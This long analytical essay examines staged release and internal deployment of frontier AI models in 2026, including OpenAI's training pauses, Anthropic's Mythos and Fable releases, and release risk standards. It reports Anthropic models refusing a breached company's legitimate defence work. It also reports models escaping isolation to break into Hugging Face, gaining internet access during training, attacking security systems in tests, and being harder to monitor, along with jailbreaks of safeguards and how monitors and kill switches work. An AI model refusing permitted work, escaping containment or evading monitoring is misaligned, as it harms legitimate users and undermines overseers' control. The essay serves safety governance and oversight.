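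The British government asked a group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. The group made 22 recommendations, including that similar trials give the first dose to only one person and wait for any reaction before dosing anyone else, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. Its final report also called for outside expert advice on higher-risk trials and a broader approach to choosing the dose, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. European regulators issued a guideline on reducing the risks of first-in-human trials in 2007. A later review, *Living in LALA land?*, concludes that the Duff group's recommendations considerably affected how researchers ran such trials.

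An AI developer that gives 10,000 people access in the same minute is making a similar mistake, even if it calls them a first stage. If it admitted them over several days, it could stop after the first reports.

### What early stages miss

Early users often differ from later ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter safety from summer driving, and note that one test vehicle can't sample every region where a fleet will operate. Volunteers for a new AI product are probably more skilled and more forgiving than the public, so they may work around problems that would harm someone else. Cloudflare releases some changes to its free customers first, which protects its most critical services, but those customers may use the network differently from its largest clients.

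A clean record can still help a little after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves to a setting that is probably no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the car's safety is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 90%. AI developers usually face a less favourable change, from a controlled group of users to a public that includes people who want to cause harm.

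An early stage may include no one who would seriously try to defeat the model's safeguards. If one user in 10,000 would, a random group of 500 has only a 5% chance of including such a person, and vetting lowers that chance further. The developer can partly compensate by paying skilled testers to attack the model, but a lack of misuse by vetted users is little evidence that the safeguards will withstand attack.

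Harm can also appear long after a stage seems to have gone well. Attarwala describes trials of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Researchers gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks and saw no sign of liver damage. In the next trial, a patient suddenly developed liver failure in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped giving anyone the drug, but this could not undo its effects on people who had already taken it. Seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five of them died.

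Developers can't take back a model's weights once they publish them. A clean record from hosted access is weak evidence about what will happen after publication, because hosted users can't remove the safeguards.

Waiting can also cause harm, especially when the existing alternative is dangerous. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner argue that developers cannot realistically get conclusive evidence that driverless cars are safe before deploying them, and that faster deployment could prevent losses that human drivers cause. They suggest starting once there is a sound, evidence-based expectation that the cars will meet a safety target, then using operating data to raise confidence in that expectation. They consider a strong safety culture essential, which seems right because the company has to be willing to stop when the data is bad.

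### Whether small improvements need stages

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, doubted that staged release was usually worth asking for. In *Staged release*, he argued that most new models are only slightly more capable than existing ones, so there is little need to introduce them gradually. He also thought stages would add little if a company tested thoroughly, left a safety margin, built strong safeguards and monitored for misuse. But he doubted that any company was doing all of this very well, and he expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

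A commenter replied that the argument holds only if the new model does little more than its predecessors and has no weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would find. The commenter added that staged release means not publishing the weights immediately, which is valuable in itself for the most capable models.

The reply is persuasive about undiscovered weaknesses, since a small improvement in ability can come with a serious new fault. CrowdStrike's update, for example, was designed to be minor. Stein-Perlman's own exception also matters more now. When he wrote, models had not yet shown warning signs of dangerous abilities, but OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity risk.

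He tentatively proposes that companies first release a frontier model without fine-tuning, which lets users retrain it, or powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks. Alternatively, they could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to a group small enough to monitor closely, provided they do monitor it. He says he just made this up and that there is probably a better version.

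## Deciding to use a model inside the company

Giving a new model to the company's own staff first is cautious in that it limits use to a small, known group, but staff can give the model far more access than a customer would. At OpenAI, a model used by staff can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

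### Why release is too late for the first decision

Some of the danger comes even earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Many of the tasks involve tools, so the model runs code and takes other actions while training is still shaping its behaviour.

OpenAI has stricter controls at this stage, partly because the model hasn't yet had the safety training and reviews it would need for release. Researchers also sometimes run a model on a larger scale than customers do. 日本時事新聞 mentions a group of 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Training also involves too many actions for a person to look at each one.

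Policies built around release only partly cover these risks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold must have adequate safeguards before deployment. OpenAI extends this requirement to development only at the next level, "Critical", where it applies whether or not the company plans to release the model.

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model mainly responsible, so a gate before public release would never have applied to it. A gate before staff use might not have helped either, because the harm happened during a test. Developers therefore need to decide whether a model is safe to train and test at all, and then make another decision before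 staff use it.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. It was concerned enough that in February 2026 it held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to an early version, which it had never done before. The review examined the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched what its developers intended. Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not cause damage when it interacted with the company's internal infrastructure.

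Anthropic judged the review successful and made Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February, six weeks before it published the system card and announced a limited release to partners. The card describes the model as the company's best-aligned yet by almost every available measure, but also reports that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning, and includes examples from early internal versions. Anthropic also found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model. It concluded that the overall risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

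A day of testing is long enough to find frequent failures but not rare ones. The frequent ones would do the most damage if hundreds of staff started using the model at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for 24 hours on tasks that take an hour each. If none of the 24,000 tasks causes damage, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in 8,000 tasks. Staff who then gave the model 50,000 similar tasks a day could still see about six failures daily.

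A review this short also can't include a task that takes three days, or show what happens once staff come to trust the model and check its work less often. It is a reasonable condition for starting limited, closely monitored use, but weak evidence for giving the model broad permissions.

### What OpenAI learned from its own staff's use

A few months later, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after staff use on long tasks exposed failures that tests had missed. According to Tarre, the model's work led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, but the persistence that made it useful also gave it more opportunities to do things users didn't want.

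By late July, OpenAI had restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company first used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment on long tasks. The company also added monitoring that covers the whole course of a task, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

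The new tests were best suited to finding failures like the ones staff had already seen. Restoring only limited access was sensible because staff would again discover the next unfamiliar failure only by using the model.

### The summer training pause

The Hugging Face incident led to a much broader halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

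OpenAI's second stated reason for slowing down was the early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios.

During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring. Until then, the company had concentrated monitoring on staff use and the training runs it considered most dangerous, leaving some training and other work with tools unmonitored. The extended monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.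 OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

OpenAI ended the two-week pause once it had made these improvements. Its announcement did not specify a failure rate or test score that the models had to meet. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

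Four days later, OpenAI published measurements of Astra's behaviour. In one test, the company gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

This is a large improvement, and the test was modelled on a real failure. But the runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently, so the company would need to repeat the tests as those runs progressed.

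### The second pause

On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. The company's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. If the alarm was in the highest category, this was much slower than the 30-minute rule from August required.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with internal work in which those models used tools, but kept ChatGPT and the public API running, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese report. Keeping the public services running was reasonable, since the concern was about the unreleased models. The company considered the incident less serious than the one in July, but decided not to restart the training run involved. It planned to begin a new run with more measures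 to improve alignment, even though the old one had already included penalties for this kind of behaviour.

Before resuming, OpenAI added controls at two independent layers to block the route the model had used. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. During the pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (OpenAI).

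An attack on the containment is better evidence than a list of completed improvements because it can prove the company wrong, as several attacks did here. But fixing the flaws that today's agents found doesn't show that none remain, and a more capable model might find others. The attacks therefore have to continue after training resumes, and OpenAI now runs them continually.

### Separate conditions for each stage

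On 18 November, OpenAI set out how it protects models during research, staff use and release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems, with no internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real company work, with access to the internet, code and infrastructure | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring |
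| Release | Tasks for customers and the public | Alignment, misuse filters and investigation of suspicious accounts |

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model, it has to be less isolated, because it needs access to real systems to be useful. OpenAI therefore requires an alignment evaluation before a model leaves the research environment.

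One part of this evaluation looks for specific failures, such as the model getting around safety or security restrictions. Another replays records of work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. This adds programming work, which OpenAI's earlier study of replayed ChatGPT conversations left out. But records of what staff asked an older model to do may not include the longer or riskier tasks they will give a more capable one.

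OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes out its intention to cheat before acting is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. Once staff start using the model, the company monitors all of its activity, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. Codex users must generally also turn on an automatic reviewer that checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. Before release, the company reviews the alerts from staff use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats monitoring during staff use as a separate source of evidence from fixed tests.

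For research work, OpenAI has built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if researchers did not include an off switch in their programs, and output also stops if the control itself fails. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In September, the company took two and a half hours to stop the job after detecting the problem. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have helped little. Pausing the job first and investigating afterwards would save more time, and OpenAI now pauses jobs automatically if its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

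### Who can check these decisions

At OpenAI, two internal bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, do most of the checking. Governments may hear about a decision only because the company chooses to tell them. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

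The public usually learns of these decisions after they take effect. OpenAI disclosed the 28 August restart on 1 September. It stopped training on 20 September, but the pause became public only on 25 September, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports. The company described the 1 October restart on 23 October, so training had been running again for three weeks before outsiders could question whether the evidence was good enough.

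METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, published their own findings on the Hugging Face incident. In a separate pilot review, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that they had not verified this. The review shows that outside reviewers can find problems the company has missed, and that they need continued access to check the fixes themselves rather than take the company's word.

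A decision not to pause is just as hard to check. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios). According to 千龙网, by late September, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. The August argument may have been sound for the behaviour Anthropic had in mind, but outsiders would need the company's internal monitoring results to judge.

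OpenAI has a policy of disclosing safety failures, even if they caused no harm, when it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, although the incident may reflect badly on a deployment that the same group reviewed. The company could reduce this conflict of interest by letting someone outside the group settle these disputes. At the start of a pause, it could also publish its conditions for resuming work, so that outsiders could compare them with the evidence it later reports.

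## How frontier models have been released in stages

Once a company is satisfied with how a model behaves when its own staff use it, it has to choose the first outside users. OpenAI faced an early version of this choice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, such as fake news and spam. OpenAI first released a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, which wrote far better. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

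OpenAI limited how capable the public model was, but not who could use it. It published the weights each time, so it couldn't withdraw a version after releasing it. Public use of the weaker versions could give only limited evidence of what people would do with the full model, so OpenAI gave the larger versions to research partners before publishing them.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of GPT-2, how soon other groups would build something similar, what signs of real use it could find, and how much demand there was for good uses. By August, four research groups were studying the larger models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that in one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious,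 but it published the 774-million-parameter version. It added that a partner's findings or malicious use of that version could still change its plan to publish the full model, but did not say how much misuse would be enough.

The partners' research influenced the final release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The small increase over the 774-million version made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. But one partner retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

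Withholding the full GPT-2 model protected people less as other developers built comparable ones. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models by November. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that staged the release of its own text generator, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His criticism seems fair as a judgement of GPT-2's danger, but the staged release was more useful as a trial of the method, since it showed that a few partners testing the full model could learn things that months of public use of the smaller models could not reveal.

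### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to member organisations of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use.

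Anthropic limited the release because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic expected other models to have it soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

According to a footnote in the model's system card, Anthropic's decision to limit the release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic judged that the risks the policy covers remained low, and that catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons, for example, would have stayed low even with general release. The limit was therefore voluntary, so the policy set no test for lifting it.

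In broad terms, Anthropic said that before releasing models this capable to everyone, it would need safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce and refine these safeguards with a less risky model from its Opus line. This was a sensible plan because some public users would attack the safeguards, providing evidence that Glasswing's vetted members could not.

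Glasswing's members initially had to keep much of what they learned confidential. Under pressure to be more open, Anthropic later let them share findings with other security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. These new members had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic also warned there that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

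### The launch and removal of Fable 5

A week after the 2 June announcement, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company had gone from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to a public release in under three months. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. The work must therefore have been well advanced by 2 June, though readers of that day's announcement would not have guessed that release was so close.

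Anthropic released one model in two forms. In Claude Fable 5, the general version, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers. If they detect cybersecurity work, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* estimates that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity block, to the Glasswing partners.

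Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of attacks by outside testers in a bug bounty as evidence for the safeguards. None of the attacks produced a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. Another outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known tricks. But the UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

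AISI's result deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak. Under the rule of three, those hours are compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of effort. A hundred people could put in that many hours in an afternoon. Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually and aimed to make success slow and difficult enough to detect. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it spot attacks.

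Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. The letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to either model, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

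Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also saw no risk that other public models didn't pose.

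The government, by contrast, said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that such a review was not required. The immediate cause is clear, but we don't know why officials considered this bypass serious enough for a worldwide shutdown.

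Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he ended the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also interrupted more harmless programming work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the decision to Anthropic's promises to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

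According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If that is right, the new classifier can't fully explain why the government changed its mind, and the promises probably mattered at least as much.

Neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed rule for how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion.

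### GPT-5.6 Sol: a preview for approved customers

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. ABC News reports that officials had approved about 20 customers. OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the norm because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including defenders. It agreed to the process because it thought this was the best way to reach general release within weeks.

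OpenAI's own policy did not require such a narrow initial release. The company had rated Sol below Critical for cybersecurity because, in tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. Even so, it cited the uncertainty of such tests as a reason to release the model in phases.

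OpenAI's preview was partly meant to show whether the safeguards let legitimate users do their normal work. Use by twenty approved organisations can test that quite well, but it reveals little about misuse. OpenAI said the next stage would follow further testing and coordination with its partners and the government, but did not specify what results would be required.

The most serious incident involving Sol happened during an internal test in July, when it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The test ran with OpenAI's production safeguards turned off.

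### GPT-6 Astra: general release with some abilities held back

OpenAI had stronger evidence of danger for Astra than for any earlier model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer once a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had reached the Critical level.

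OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them. Anthropic had responded to similar abilities in April by keeping Mythos Preview from the public.

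OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", meaning that it helped defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. This at least ties the next stage to how the model performs in the current one. But OpenAI gave no figures for how much the model should help defenders or how far the potential for misuse should fall, so outsiders can't tell whether a later expansion meets the condition.

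The general release depended on new safeguards, and OpenAI had delayed Astra by several weeks to build and test them. In one set of tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 59%, compared with over 99% at Sol's 41% rate.

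Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. Separate classifiers screen for misuse, and the company investigates suspicious accounts. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so two people using the same product may have access to different capabilities. The 91.5% refusal rate is good evidence that one layer improved, but an attacker has to defeat every layer, and the rate doesn't measure how often that would happen.

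OpenAI also needed evidence that Astra would not cause harm on its own initiative. Besides the test in which Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, OpenAI placed the model in office tasks just after an automatic reviewer had blocked one of its actions. The model could stop or look for a safer method, but it failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

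Astra's results were not perfect in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. This result is probably a better guide to everyday use than the perfect scores, because OpenAI had paid special attention in training to the kind of boundaries that the other tests measured. Halving the failure rate is progress, but the total number of failures can still rise if people give the new model more than twice as much work.

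OpenAI also reported that misbehaviour by Astra would be harder to detect from its written reasoning than misbehaviour by Sol. To catch misbehaviour that remained after training, the company extended the monitoring it used internally to all external use of Astra with tools. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review it. If it flags an action in a task running through the API, the task stops.

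OpenAI released Astra to the public without first previewing it to selected customers, but it did use evidence from earlier releases. It keeps the jailbreaks that people find in one model and tests them on the next. A staged release can therefore improve the safeguards on a later model even when its findings come too late to change the current one.

### Restricted versions become permanent

By autumn, rival companies were releasing frontier models within weeks of each other. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed Astra on 30 September, and Anthropic updated its pair of models twice between September and November. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the first update, in which Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

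In November, Anthropic repeated the arrangement with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Paying subscribers and developers could use Fable 5.2, the general version, which costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who can apply through separate programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

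The purpose of limited access had changed by this point. Mythos Preview's restriction was supposed to last until safeguards were ready. The later Mythos models are versions without some of those safeguards, so Anthropic has no reason to give them to everyone, though it can increase the number of people who qualify.

Trusted access programmes match permissions to a user's work. For biology, Anthropic planned to let a few researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry blocks but with its cybersecurity block in place. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had previously given security teams fewer restrictions on Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic expanded the program to Mythos 5.1, with three tiers of access, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Organisations could now apply for the tier that suited their work instead of waiting for an invitation.

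Giving members of an access program abilities that safeguards block for the public is a more precise form of staged rollout than a single public launch date. However, a criminal who steals a member's account gets those abilities too.

### What opened the later stages

| Model | First outside users | Reason for the limit | Condition for widening | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Public, smallest version only; partners later studied larger ones | Fake or abusive text in bulk | No serious misuse or worrying research findings | Full release after nine months |
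| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Glasswing's 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Attackers could use its cyber skills | Safeguards strong enough for the public | About 150 more organisations, then Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Fable: public; Mythos: Glasswing partners | Same cyber skills, plus biology | Better safeguards and wider vetting | Removed after three days, back by 1 July |
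| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 20 approved customers | Government request, and uncertainty about testing | More testing and coordination | Involved in the Hugging Face break-in in July |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Public, with advanced cyber functions for testers only | Critical cyber rating | Right balance of defensive benefit and misuse risk | Planned expansion through Daybreak Blue |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Fable: paying users; Mythos: vetted specialists | Cyber and biology misuse | Specialists qualify by application | Both versions continue side by side |

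In an ideal staged rollout, evidence from one stage justifies the next. GPT-2's release comes closest, because OpenAI based its final decision partly on what its partners had found. But OpenAI also had less reason to wait because other developers had larger models, and it wanted to finish its demonstration of staged release.

Most of the evidence Anthropic published from Glasswing's first months was about benefits. The discovery of more than 10,000 flaws is a strong argument for giving more defenders the model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the public could use it safely. New safeguards made public release possible, and the most relevant experience with them came from other Claude models, whose classifiers Anthropic extended for Fable 5. On 2 June, Anthropic also predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without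 adequate protection, which made a long delay look less useful.

Political approval determined when GPT-5.6 was previewed and when Fable 5 returned. Officials may have had good technical reasons in both cases, but they did not publish a result that either model had to achieve. OpenAI spent the extra weeks for Astra on safeguards, and the evidence that they worked came from its own tests.

A developer can reasonably begin a new release stage after adding safeguards, because they change the system that people will use. But most of the evidence on how well the safeguards withstand attack will come only after release.

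### Who benefits from limited access

When a private company limits access to a model, it gains a say in who can defend themselves against cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI companies help decide who gets that advantage. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large firms, some of which sell security products. When the US government took over deciding who got access in June, it first restored Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations, while Glasswing's foreign partners waited. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

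The argument for giving some organisations early access is that somebody has to go first, and the owners of widely used software can protect the most people. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the fix also protects millions of users who will never qualify for access. Astra's limits hinder some defenders, but OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argues that without safeguards the same abilities would help attackers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

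The strength of this argument depends on how long the head start lasts and what defenders do with it. On 26 June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well on ExploitBench. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and Anthropic identified checking, reporting and patching them as the bottleneck. An attacker with another model could still exploit a flaw that a partner has found but not fixed.

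Glasswing also leaves many people out. It had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic's later *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* helps address this gap by announcing $35 million in credits for groups that help volunteers secure open-source software.

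Safety restrictions can block legitimate defenders, as happened to Hugging Face. When the company was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's models, it asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. Forlini reports that Hugging Face had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. A developer that limits access for safety therefore needs a way to admit legitimate defenders within hours, because an organisation under attack can't wait for an application to be processed.

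## The risk standards AI companies set for release

Companies mostly attached loose conditions to these releases, such as better safeguards, more testing or the right calibration. Each company also has a written policy on catastrophic risk, meant to set the acceptable level of risk before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

### Three ways to judge the same risk

An absolute standard limits the risk from the model itself, regardless of what other systems exist. A marginal standard limits how much a release adds to existing risk. Under a comparative standard, a developer may release a model if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

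The same model can fail one of these standards and pass the others. Suppose that, with existing AI systems, the chance of attackers causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people is 100 in 10,000 each year. A company estimates a 10 in 10,000 chance each year that attackers would cause such a disaster with its new model's help. Nine-tenths of that risk would exist without the release, because the attackers would use a rival's model instead, so the release raises the total only to 101 in 10,000. The company also expects the model to save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research.

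| Standard | Invented limit | Result for this model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
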